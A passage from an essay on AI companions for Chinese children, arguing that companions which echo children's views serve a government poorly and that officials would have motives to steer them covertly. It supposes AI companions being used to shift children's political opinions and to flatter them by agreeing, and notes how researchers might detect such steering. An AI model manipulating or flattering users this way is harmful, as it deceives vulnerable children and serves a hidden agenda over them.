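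Indifference is a more common problem for a government than dissent. The Government of Canada's *Changing ideological influence in China*, a review of surveys, concludes that values in Chinese society have become more diverse and that interest in ideology has declined. The review describes the internet's popularity as still growing, so it is probably too old to be good evidence about today's teenagers. But if its conclusions still hold, many children would have no political view for their companion to amplify.

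Echoing also fails to serve a government that changes its position. For over three decades, China told most couples to have only one child. It now allows three and wants more births. A girl whose parents and grandparents all say that one child is plenty will probably say so too, and an echoing companion will agree with her. In this case most people hold the outdated view, and the companion would help to preserve it. The same could happen after a change of alliance or an official reassessment of a former leader. On such questions a government would have a real motive to steer, and researchers would have a good chance of detecting the steering, because companions that used to agree with children would begin to disagree with most of them in the same direction.
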